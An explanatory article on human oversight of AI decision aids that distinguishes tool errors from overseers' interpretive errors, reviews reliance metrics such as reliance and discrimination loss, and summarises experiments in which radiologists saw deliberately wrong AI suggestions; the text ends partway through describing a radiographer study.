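# Separating tool errors from interpretive errors in human oversight of AI

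## What stands between a tool's output and a person's verdict

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people monitor an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Examples include a radiologist checking an AI's reading of a scan and a programmer reviewing code that an AI wrote. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires oversight for high-risk systems, on the view that technical safeguards leave some risk. But oversight fails easily. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes overseers who miss wrong outputs, intervene badly, and introduce errors and biases of their own.

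Overseers seldom look at an AI system's workings directly. They read its output or information about it, such as an answer, an alert, a probability or an explanation. Here, the tool is whatever supplies that information, the overseer is the person who reads it (in medicine, the doctor or the patient), and the verdict is the overseer's final judgement on a case. A verdict can be wrong because the tool reported something false, because the overseer misinterpreted the report, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the verdict alone.

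### From input to verdict

One of Gaube and colleagues' worked examples is software that searches CT scans of the head for bleeding. The input is a scan, and the output is a probability of bleeding with suspect regions highlighted. A screen displays that output. The radiologist then has to notice it, understand it, weigh it against everything else they know (their own look at the images, the patient's symptoms, how often this software has been wrong before) and decide whether the patient is bleeding.

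Any of these steps can fail. For the human steps, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the information is available to the overseer, whether the overseer detects it, and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. Delayed or scattered logs limit availability, poor interfaces and lapses of attention hinder detection, and prior beliefs and the perceived downsides of intervening can distort interpretation. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for manufacturers, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), describes much the same sequence, in which users perceive information from a device, interpret it and then make decisions.

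An overseer can reach the right verdict and still be unable to act on it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) adopt from earlier work four requirements for effective oversight: enough knowledge, the power to intervene, control over one's own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. If a radiologist correctly judges that the software missed a bleed but has no authority to change the report, the patient may still come to harm. That harm would result from the tool's error and the radiologist's lack of authority, not from a misreading of the output.

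### Tool error and interpretive error

Scoring these errors requires a reference standard, meaning the best available answer to the case, such as a follow-up scan or the agreed opinion of a panel of specialists. A tool error is an output that is false by that standard, or that omits something the tool is supposed to report. An interpretive error is a conclusion that the output and the overseer's other evidence, taken together, do not support. A well-supported conclusion is therefore not an interpretive error, even if it is false. Failing to notice something on the screen counts as an interpretive error, but if the information never reached the screen, its omission is a tool error.

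Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes two cases from safety reports that illustrate the distinction. In the first, some people with home ECG devices saw the result "normal sinus rhythm" while they were having a heart attack, and some of them put off seeking care. The devices could not detect heart attacks, and their makers did not offer them for that purpose. Assuming the rhythm readings were accurate, there was no tool error. The users concluded from a normal rhythm that their hearts were fine, which the output did not support, even if its wording made that conclusion tempting. In the second case, a patient's blood sugar fell too low after someone gave the insulin that a dosing program recommended but not the accompanying carbohydrates. The program's output was complete, but the person acted on only part of it. The remedy would depend on whether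 they missed, misunderstood or ignored the rest.

Medical regulation has a related concept, the use error. The FDA defines it as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected, leads to a result the user did not expect, is not caused solely by device failure, and did or could cause harm. The definition leaves room for overlap, and the guidance recognises hazards that involve both use and device failure. An interpretive error is judged against the evidence in front of the overseer rather than the manufacturer's expectation, and it need not threaten harm. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* associates use-related issues with a higher risk of recall, but that category can include using a device in a setting unlike the original one, which differs from misreading its output.

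Calling something a tool error identifies where the falsehood is without assigning blame for it. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) adapt the surgical practice of meeting to review cases that went wrong. One of their illustrative cases involves methotrexate, a drug for which confusing a weekly dose with a daily one can be dangerous. The patient's medication history was incomplete, a pill bottle from elsewhere listed a daily dose, and the AI followed the bottle. Its recommendation was wrong, so this is a tool error, even though the problem began with the input.

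### Four combinations, one of them hard

The tool's output and the person's verdict can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. When a question has two possible answers, each combination corresponds to a single behaviour, and *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) classifies decisions this way.

| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
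| Output right | Overseer follows a right output | Overseer overrules a right output |
| Output wrong | Overseer overrules a wrong output | Overseer follows a wrong output |

With more than two possible answers, the bottom right cell, "output wrong, verdict wrong", can include both cases where the person accepted a wrong output and cases where they rejected it but made a different mistake. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of an image-labelling task with 1,000 categories, an AI that is right 10% of the time, and a person, Blake, who is right 50% of the time alone but can always tell when the AI is right. Blake accepts every correct label and works out the rest unaided, reaching 55% accuracy. The other 45% of the images all fall in the bottom right cell, although Blake rejected every wrong label.

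That cell is the hard one to interpret, even with two answers. Researchers usually call it over-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how reliance is measured, defines as accepting incorrect advice. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and object that it depends on facts nobody had at the time. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the AI predicts for both that the borrower will repay. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the outcome-graded definition, a loan officer who accepted both predictions relied on the AI appropriately once and inappropriately once, even though the applications were identical. Fok and Weld prefer to grade the strategy by asking whether the overseer deferred to the AI when it was more likely than the overseer to be right.

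Their example is a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the question has two possible answers and the person and the AI make mistakes independently, the AI is wrong in about 15 of every million cases where they disagree. Someone who follows the AI in one of those 15 cases reaches a false verdict by a sound method. Even if the AI were only 90% accurate, it would be wrong in one disagreement out of seven, and following it would still be the better bet unless something else about the case shifted the odds toward the person's answer by more than a factor of six.

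Sometimes a person has evidence for checking a tool's output before reaching a verdict. Fok and Weld mention an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights an artefact outside the lung as its explanation. If the diagnosis is wrong and a radiologist sees the highlight but accepts the diagnosis anyway, the radiologist has added an interpretive error to the tool's error. In another example, an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, so anyone who read to the end had evidence that the label was wrong.

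It is less clear whether someone who did not have time to read to the end made an interpretive error. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants had a sample solution and 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, which is under 15 seconds per answer. They had access to the evidence of every mistake, but arguably too little time to use most of it. Researchers who count interpretive errors have to decide which evidence an overseer could reasonably have used, and stricter choices will produce higher error counts for the same behaviour.

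The top right cell has a milder version of the same problem. An overseer who overrules a correct output may have had good reasons that happened to be misleading, such as a symptom that nearly always indicates a different condition.

People can also reach the right verdict despite errors. Suppose the software wrongly gives a bleeding patient a 4% probability of bleeding, and a tired radiologist misreads it as 40%, looks again and finds the bleed. Someone who habitually distrusts machines will also sometimes overrule a wrong output without having detected the error. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) notes that, for people who start out confident in their own answer, resisting the AI's advice helps when the AI is wrong and hurts when it is right, so resistance alone is no sign of good judgement. Counting wrong verdicts therefore misses some interpretive errors,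 just as it wrongly includes some reasonable decisions.

### Two teams with the same score

Suppose two teams each judge 200 items and get 20 wrong. The first team's tool is wrong on only those 20 items, and the team follows it every time. The second team's tool is always right, but the team overrules it 20 times.

| | Compliant team | Overruling team |
|---|---|---|
| Output right, verdict right | 180 | 180 |
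| Output right, verdict wrong | 0 | 20 |
| Output wrong, verdict right | 0 | 0 |
| Output wrong, verdict wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Tool's accuracy | 90% | 100% |
| Team's accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Someone who knew only the bottom row might send both teams on the same course. A course on trusting the tool might help the overruling team but not the compliant team, which already trusts it completely. A course on scepticism would not help the overruling team, which has no tool errors left to catch, and would help the compliant team only if its members could tell the 20 bad outputs from the 180 good ones. Retraining the tool would help the compliant team but could not help the overruling team. Schoeffer and colleagues make the same point about experiments, where two changes to a system can look equally effective although one makes people overrule the AI more often and the other less often.

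*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports on 122 items, of which the AI answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. One form of assistance, called Top-2, raised people's accuracy well above their unaided level on the 46 items but gave no meaningful gain on the 76. A single score for all 122 items would have hidden this difference. Separating the items still does not establish whether people who adopted a wrong answer had the means to reject it.

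Errors can be repaired in many ways. Gaube and colleagues distinguish overriding a single output, which protects one patient, from retraining or redesigning the system, which protects later ones. Mui and colleagues match retraining, revised prompts and guardrails to faults in the model. For faults elsewhere, their remedies include clinician education, redesigned workflows, and outputs that link to their sources. If the overseer misunderstood a score because of how the screen presented it, changing the display may do more than training the overseer or the model. Different human errors may also need different repairs. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people with an ideal user who has the same information. They point out that someone with a mistaken idea of the AI's accuracy may just need to see its track record, while someone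 who knows the record and still picks the wrong cases to follow may need better incentives or a better display.

### Replacing one part at a time

The most direct way to find out which part to repair is a substitution test, in which an experimenter replaces the tool or the overseer with a better one, holds the other fixed, and measures how much accuracy improves. A flawless tool would eliminate the compliant team's 20 errors if its members kept following it. The same swap would change nothing for the overruling team, whose tool was already flawless. For the hard cell, the useful test is to replace the overseer. If a more careful reader with the same screen and the same time rejects the bad output, then the evidence against it was available to the original overseer.

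In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a system that captioned images in three stages. A detector listed the objects and activities in the picture, a language model composed candidate captions, and a reranker picked the best. The researchers paid online workers to correct the output of one stage, fed the corrected version back into the system, and had workers rate the new captions. Fixing the reranker improved results by 27%, more than the 18% from fixing the detector, which the designers had assumed was the part to work on. Fixing the language model improved results by 3%.

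The same experiments showed complications that also apply to people. Some fixes made captions worse. In one image, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed it from the list, the language model wrote about a person instead of a teddy bear in glasses, because it gave that phrase a low probability. An overseer who has learned to discount a tool's exaggerated warnings could make a similar mistake when the tool is replaced by one that doesn't exaggerate. Two stages can also depend on each other, so that results improve much only when both are fixed together.

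*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an error in a team of AI agents as decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, turns failure into success. When several errors qualify, the paper blames the earliest. That rule is awkward for oversight because the tool acts before the overseer. Whenever either a better output or a better interpretation alone would have prevented the failure, the tool gets all the blame, and training the overseer is overlooked as a remedy.

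Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reviewers cannot diagnose an AI agent's failures from the record without the swap, because someone reading a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. Their argument applies with some force to case reviews. Two clinicians who tried out the scheme of Mui and colleagues on five illustrative cases agreed on all 20 classifications, but two readers can label a record alike without identifying the cause. All five cases also had faulty AI recommendations, so they did not test whether reviewers can distinguish a bad output from a misread one. Asking the overseer what caused a failure is no more reliable. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes a game in which people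 worked with several AI agents and learned the results late, and interprets their play as evidence of bias in how they attributed errors.

Holding everything else fixed is hard, even with software. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a program partway through 24 runs, restored it several times, and checked whether it continued as the original had. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases at a low rate of simulated tool failures and in 20 at a higher rate. The saved state had left out the program's position in a stream of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every discrepancy. Researchers can't reset a radiologist this way, and one who has already judged a scan may remember it. Researchers who change the tool therefore often have to change the readers too, and compare averages across many cases instead of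 replaying a single one.

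## Measuring an overseer against an ideal user of the same information

Experimenters can sometimes calculate how well a better radiologist would have done with the same screen and the same knowledge, even though they can seldom test one. Guo and colleagues did this kind of calculation for three published experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's advice. Their ideal user has the same information as the real participants and always draws the best-supported conclusion from it. If the ideal user would also have got a case wrong, interpreting the information better could not have prevented the error.

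### Counting right and wrong switches

Researchers more often measure reliance by counting outcomes. In the procedure from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), participants judge a case alone, see the AI's advice, and judge the case again. The researchers set aside cases where the first judgement matched the advice, because a participant who then keeps their answer could be relying on their own judgement or on the AI's. In a yes-or-no task, that leaves four outcomes: the participant rightly switches to the AI's answer, wrongly switches to it, rightly stays with their own answer, or wrongly stays with it. Ten of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* use this approach.

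Two ratios summarise the four counts. Relative AI reliance is how often the participant switched to the AI's advice when their first judgement was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the participant kept their first judgement when it was right and the advice was wrong. A perfect participant would score 1 on both, though Schemmer and colleagues expect nobody to do so in practice, partly because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could learn.

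Guo and colleagues object that such counts can be misleading about whether a person relies on an AI too much or too little. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right on 70 of them. The person follows the AI on 80 cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right. On average, they will follow it on 56 cases where it is right and 24 where it is wrong, and overrule it on 14 where it is right and 6 where it is wrong. That gives them 62 right answers. Their main problem looks like over-reliance, because they wrongly followed the AI 24 times and wrongly overruled it only 14 times, yet following it every time would have given them 70 right answers.

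According to Guo and colleagues, the count mixes errors from wrong beliefs about the AI's accuracy with errors from poor use of the information in each case, although the two may need different remedies. The count also gives every wrong switch the same weight, whether the person's own answer was about as likely to be right as the AI's or far more likely.

### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

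Guo and colleagues start with the reliance level, the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. This share is a poor measure of skill. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, the AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no cases, and the person follows it on seven. The person could get as few as four cases right or as many as ten, depending on which seven they follow.

To see how the other quantities work, suppose again that an overseer and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. This time, 50 cases are clear and 50 are murky. The AI is right on 45 of the clear cases and 15 of the murky ones, and the overseer's first judgement is right on the rest. Anyone can see whether a case is clear or murky, but the information gives no other clue about who is right. The overseer follows the AI on 45 clear cases and 25 murky ones.

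| Strategy | Clear cases following the AI | Murky cases following the AI | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep own judgement | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Always follow the AI (baseline) | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Ideal user | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| Ideal user held to 70 follows | 50 | 20 | 72 |
| Actual overseer | 45 | 25 | 66 |

The baseline is the higher of the human's score alone and the AI's score alone, which here is 60. The ideal benchmark is the ideal user's score, 80, so choosing between the two answers case by case can add at most 20 to the baseline. The overseer's reliance level is 70% and the ideal user's is 50%, so the overseer over-relies on the AI.

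To measure how much that lowers the score, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score possible at the overseer's actual reliance level. An ideal user who had to follow the AI 70 times would follow it on all 50 clear cases and 20 murky ones, and would score 72. The reliance loss is 8, the gap between 80 and 72. The discrimination loss is 6, the gap between 72 and the overseer's 66. It arises because the overseer followed the AI on five murky cases instead of five more clear ones. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the possible gain of 20, which gives a reliance loss of 40% and a discrimination loss of 30%. The overseer achieved the remaining 30% of the possible gain.

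The overseer made 34 errors on average, and the ideal user would have made 20. Those 20 were five clear cases where the AI was wrong and 15 murky cases where the person's first judgement was wrong. Nothing in the available information distinguished these cases from the others, so the errors cannot be blamed on how the overseer interpreted it. Only a better tool, a better first judgement or more information would reduce them. Because these figures are averages, they do not show which 14 of the overseer's 34 errors were avoidable.

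In the same example, the overseer switched in 48 of the 60 cases where the AI was right, for a relative AI reliance of 80%. The ideal user would have switched in only 45, or 75%, and so looks worse on this measure. On relative self-reliance, the overseer scores 45% and the ideal user 87.5%. A trainer who aimed for 100% on both ratios would be asking for more than anyone with this information could achieve.

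The names of the two losses can mislead too. An overseer with a reliance loss of 8 won't necessarily do better by following the AI less. They would gain 8 points if they stopped following it on 20 murky cases, but if they cut back on clear and murky cases in proportion, their score would drop from 66 to about 59. Someone who followed the AI on all 100 cases would have a reliance loss of 20 and no discrimination loss, even if they couldn't tell which cases were murky. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that steps to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

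### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues published their estimates as charts without a table of values, so their findings are about which gaps are large and which are small.

Guo and colleagues first reanalysed five conditions from a 2019 experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Participants in these conditions saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with an addition such as highlighted words, similar examples or a statement of the AI's accuracy. Lai and Tan had found that people did better, and accepted the AI's answer more often, when they had more information from the AI. In the reanalysis, the AI alone outscored the participants in every condition. It also outscored an ideal user held to the participants' reliance levels. Even an unconstrained ideal user did only slightly better than the AI, because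 people's own judgements added so little. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together than either can alone.

Participants who saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those who saw highlighted words, but less discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise where the AI was better than they were. That is possible, but the figure was the same for every review, so it could not by itself have shown which of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants who saw it also accepted the AI's answers most often, and people who nearly always follow an AI have few chances to overrule it when they shouldn't.

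The next experiment, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in 2021, used multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations of the AI's answers brought no further improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance, because explanations raised scores when the AI was right and lowered them when it was wrong. The reanalysis confirmed that participants in all four conditions followed the AI more often than the ideal user would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Participants achieved only a small part of the possible gain, and most of the shortfall was discrimination loss, so telling them to trust the AI less would have addressed the smaller problem. Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that help people see where the AI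 tends to succeed and where it tends to fail.

How reliable this finding is depends on how one estimates the ideal user. When the information includes a whole text, each item is unique, so the data can't show how often the AI is right on similar items. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the collected data as if they were the complete truth. The ideal user then effectively knows each answer in advance and picks the right recommendation whenever there is one, so measuring people against this user is close to judging them by outcomes they could not have known. In the 100-case example, such a user would score 100, or 90 at the overseer's reliance level. The reliance loss would be 10 and the discrimination loss 24, reversing which loss is larger.

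Guo and colleagues call this estimate an upper bound, and they also calculated a lower bound by grouping similar cases into clusters, using held-out data to check that the clusters were not too fine. Clusters that are too coarse can make the ideal user's score too low. In the example, if they mixed clear and unclear cases, the ideal user would score only 60, and the overseer, who scored 66, would appear to do better than the ideal. For the law school questions, discrimination loss was the main source of loss under both estimates, which makes the finding much more credible.

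In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton in 2021, people assessed whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's prediction together with the defendant's profile. Others made their own prediction first and could then revise it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, people who had made their own prediction first had less reliance loss and slightly more discrimination loss. Committing to an answer first seems to have improved how often they followed the AI, but not their choice of when to follow it. An appendix that repeats the analysis with the lower bound reports that the conclusions hold, but its wording on this comparison suggests the opposite result.

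Each participant gave both a probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no answer. Guo and colleagues scored both with the same rule, 1 minus the squared error, and concluded that people were better at the probability task. Part of that difference may come from the scoring rule. Someone who answers 50% for every defendant scores 0.75, while someone who gives yes-or-no answers and is right 70% of the time scores 0.70. It is fairer to compare each score with people's unaided score on the same task. Participants with the AI did better than unaided people on probabilities, but not clearly better on yes-or-no answers.

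### What the method takes for granted

The calculation requires the overseer to make a judgement before seeing the AI's output. Without one, researchers can't tell whether a person who gave the AI's wrong answer was misled or would have made the same mistake alone. Twenty of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* record such a judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions don't include this step and that people may cling to their first guess. The re-arrest experiment supports their worry. Asking for a first judgement there appears to have changed how people relied on the AI, so an overseer measured this way may behave differently in ordinary work.

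Some experiments have no first judgement to use, as with the participants who saw the AI's prediction from the start. In their formal descriptions of all three experiments, Guo and colleagues treat the human recommendation as a draw from the answers people gave to the same item. This can give a reasonable average, but it may count a participant who would have agreed with the AI anyway as having followed it against their own view.

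The ideal user also knows the joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of case, human judgement, AI answer and truth occurs. In the 100-case example, that includes knowing that the AI is right on 90% of the disputed clear cases and 30% of the murky ones. Real participants often cannot learn this. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI with 86% accuracy, but chose the 16 test reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. They did not tell participants how accurate it was, and gave them only two practice reviews with feedback. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) came closer to a fair test. The AI was right on two of the three practice loan applications and eight of the 12 test applications, which is the same proportion, but three examples are too few for participants to learn where an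 AI goes wrong.

A blog post from Hullman's group, *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), introduces a paper written with Alex Kale and Jason Hartline and argues that researchers can attribute poor performance to bias only if the experiment gave participants the information they needed. If an overseer follows the AI on murky cases and has had no chance to learn that it does badly on them, their conclusion may be well supported by the evidence they have. The shortfall would still appear as reliance loss or discrimination loss. Before calling it interpretive error, researchers would have to show participants the AI's record on both murky and clear cases and see whether the shortfall remained. Even then, the cause of discrimination loss could be unclear, because a person may misjudge either the AI's chance of being right or their own, as Guo and colleagues note.

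The ideal user must also choose either the person's first answer or the AI's. This makes no difference on a yes-or-no question, because there is no third answer. On a multiple-choice question, though, an explanation might prompt someone to reject both answers and find the right one. The same problem arises with probabilities. Suppose the person says 40%, the AI says 80%, and re-arrest actually occurs in 60% of such cases. Under the squared-error rule, either answer has an expected score of 0.72, while someone who averages the two and says 60% can expect 0.76, which is higher than the ideal user's score. Guo and colleagues list this restriction as a limitation. Another approach, which researchers have applied to radiologists, is to estimate how much weight people give to the AI's probability and to their own evidence.

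### From choosing an answer to using information

The same group later removed the restriction. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the ideal user make any decision that the information supports. The value of a piece of information is how much it raises the ideal user's expected score. To find out whether people have already used the information, the researchers compare an ideal user who sees only the people's decisions with one who also sees the information. If the second scores much higher, the decisions did not reflect everything useful in the information.

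They applied this to a study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The total information consisted of the AI's predictions, people's own decisions and seven features of the videos, such as blurriness or a flickering face. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the total value, people's unaided decisions about 15%, and their decisions after seeing the AI's predictions about 30%. These percentages are shares of the possible improvement in score, not rates of correct answers. Even after seeing the AI's predictions, people made decisions that carried less than half as much useful information as the predictions did, a gap that improving the AI would not by itself have closed.

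If anything, the 30% overstates how well the participants did. The ideal user who reads their decisions can correct for any consistent distortion, such as a habit of exaggerating, so the figure measures how much information the decisions contain, not how accurate they are. The method can also help identify what to fix. A flickering face is a promising cue to teach or highlight, because knowing whether a video had one would have improved on people's decisions more than on the AI's predictions.

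Guo and colleagues tested whether the value of information predicts how much an AI helps. They recruited 421 people, who each estimated the prices of 12 houses and then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. The two AIs in the experiment had nearly the same average error, 14.30% and 14.51%. One had access to two features whose names and scales the researchers had disguised so that people could not interpret them. The other used only features that people could understand. The AI with the extra features reduced people's average error by 6.24 percentage points, and the other reduced it by 5.96. The difference is small, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

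The display mattered more. For the AI with the extra features, the improvement was 6.94 points when the display highlighted where the AI's prediction added something to people's own judgement, compared with 5.88 with a standard explanation and 5.96 with none. For the other AI, the improvement with the same highlighting was 5.31 points. The researchers deliberately built an information gap into the task and describe the experiment as a proof of concept, so it does not establish how large such effects would be in a hospital or a bank.

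*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of an AI's output to someone who uses it optimally from the value people actually get when they misinterpret it or give it the wrong weight. It also stresses that an AI's value to an overseer depends on what the two know jointly, so an AI that scores higher on a standard benchmark isn't necessarily a more useful adviser. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) calls for models of how people interpret information, which designers could use to decide what to highlight. It cites a 2026 paper by Guo, Wu, Hartline, Holstein and Hullman on fine-tuning language models to discover signals that complement what decision-makers already know.

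## Doctors shown deliberately wrong AI suggestions

To calculate an ideal user's score, researchers have to estimate how often the AI is right on each kind of case. Medical researchers often avoid having to do this by writing the AI's output themselves. They take images whose diagnosis they already know, attach a correct suggestion to most of them and a wrong one, called a seeded error, to the rest, and tell doctors that an AI program produced all the suggestions. The researchers know where every tool error is, and they can change the suggestion while keeping the image the same. If doctors read an image correctly without the suggestion and wrongly with it, the researchers can attribute the change to the suggestion.

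Measuring how much doctors defer to wrong AI suggestions requires knowing how often they make the same errors unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an experiment in which doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of the 51 consultations (57%) where they saw it. In other consultations, the AI's diagnosis was hidden from the doctor. When that hidden diagnosis was wrong, the doctor still gave the same one in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The difference was not statistically significant. Much of the apparent deference in the first group may have been errors the doctors would have made anyway.

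The clinical term for such deference is automation bias, a tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems. The term describes behaviour and leaves open whether it is unreasonable.

### A sham AI for mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. A purported AI system suggested a category each time. Pictures in AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) show that its screen could also display a heat map over the image. The suggested categories were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

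| Radiologists | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of readers did about equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced readers got between two and three of the 12 mammograms right on average, and the most experienced got between five and six. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale. They gave the AI a median accuracy rating of nine out of ten and their own assessments two out of ten (Hall, 2023, *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*).

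Every group departed from right suggestions about a fifth of the time, so none simply copied the AI. Radiologists can also give correct predictions too little weight. The inexperienced readers agreed with 79.7% of the right suggestions and incorrectly rated 80.2% of the mammograms that came with wrong ones. If all those incorrect ratings matched the AI's, these readers followed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong, and so could not tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. They may have done somewhat better than that, because BI-RADS has several categories and a reader can reject a wrong suggestion but still choose another wrong category. The very experienced readers followed 82.3% of the right suggestions and at most 54.5% of the wrong ones, so they could tell them apart to some degree.

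These percentages compare different sets of mammograms, however, and the 12 with wrong suggestions might have been harder to read. That seems unlikely to account for a 60-point difference among the inexperienced readers. But Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI, so one can't say how much of the difference the suggestions caused.

### The same radiographs, read four times

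Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, supplied the missing baseline by having radiologists first read without AI. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer, far more than in ordinary practice. In the last three sessions, each radiograph was labelled "normal" or "abnormal", supposedly by an AI program. The labels were wrong on the same 12 radiographs each time, four with cancer and eight without.

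In one later session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. In another, they said it would be deleted. In the last, they said it would stay, and a box also marked the suspicious region whenever the label was "abnormal". One radiologist realized the cover story was false, so the analysis includes only the other five.

| Session | Missed cancers when the label was wrongly "normal" | False alarms when the label was wrongly "abnormal" |
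|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The AI's wrong labels can explain nearly all of the missed cancers but only part of the false alarms. Without AI, the radiologists almost never missed the four cancers, but they missed 33% when the AI's result stayed on file. The eight healthy radiographs were hard to read even without AI, and the radiologists ordered unnecessary scans for about half of them unaided. That is roughly three-fifths of the false alarm rate they reached with the AI's result on file. Someone who saw only the sessions with AI would have blamed the label for all the false alarms.

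Telling radiologists that the AI's result would stay on file raised false alarms from 80.5% to 86.0%. Missed cancers also rose, from 26.7% to 33.0%, but that difference was not statistically significant. Five radiologists reading eight images make 40 readings, so the change in false alarms amounts to about two readings. The radiologists saw the same images and labels in both sessions, so a misreading of the evidence is unlikely to explain the change. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that doctors are less willing to contradict an AI when a record of the disagreement exists and could be used against them in court. If they are right, better training in reading X-rays or AI output would not fix this part of the problem, but a change in record-keeping might.

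Radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes, 20.7% against 33.0%, even though the missed cancers had no box around them. Bernstein and colleagues think that boxes on other images may have saved the radiologists effort, leaving more attention for images labelled "normal". But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also have helped. However, Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), which reports on 220 doctors reading chest X-rays, warns that doctors may rely too much on an AI that points to a specific area.

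Missed cancers also rose in an experiment with a commercial AI. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, chose 60 mammograms so that the AI was wrong on 28 of them. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read all 60 without AI and then again with it six weeks later. Their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% on cancers that the AI missed. But where the AI raised a false alarm, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the mammograms, up from 21% without AI.

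Eye-tracking data may help explain the missed cancers. On these images, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a small difference of about two points per minute. Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort, according to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), an account of the published study. If they are right, some of these errors happened before the reader had weighed the AI's opinion against their own, because the reader never saw the lesion. A reader can check a false alarm by looking at the place the AI marked, but has to search the whole image to catch a miss.

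### Gains from right feedback, losses from wrong feedback

An AI that misleads doctors when it is wrong may still be worth having if it helps enough when it is right. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, measured both effects with 94 radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, 54 of them students. Each participant received three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand from a pool of 21. They judged whether anything was wrong first without AI feedback, then after seeing a heat map of where the AI had focused, and finally after seeing the AI's diagnosis with its percentage confidence. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, so the researchers did not need to plant errors.

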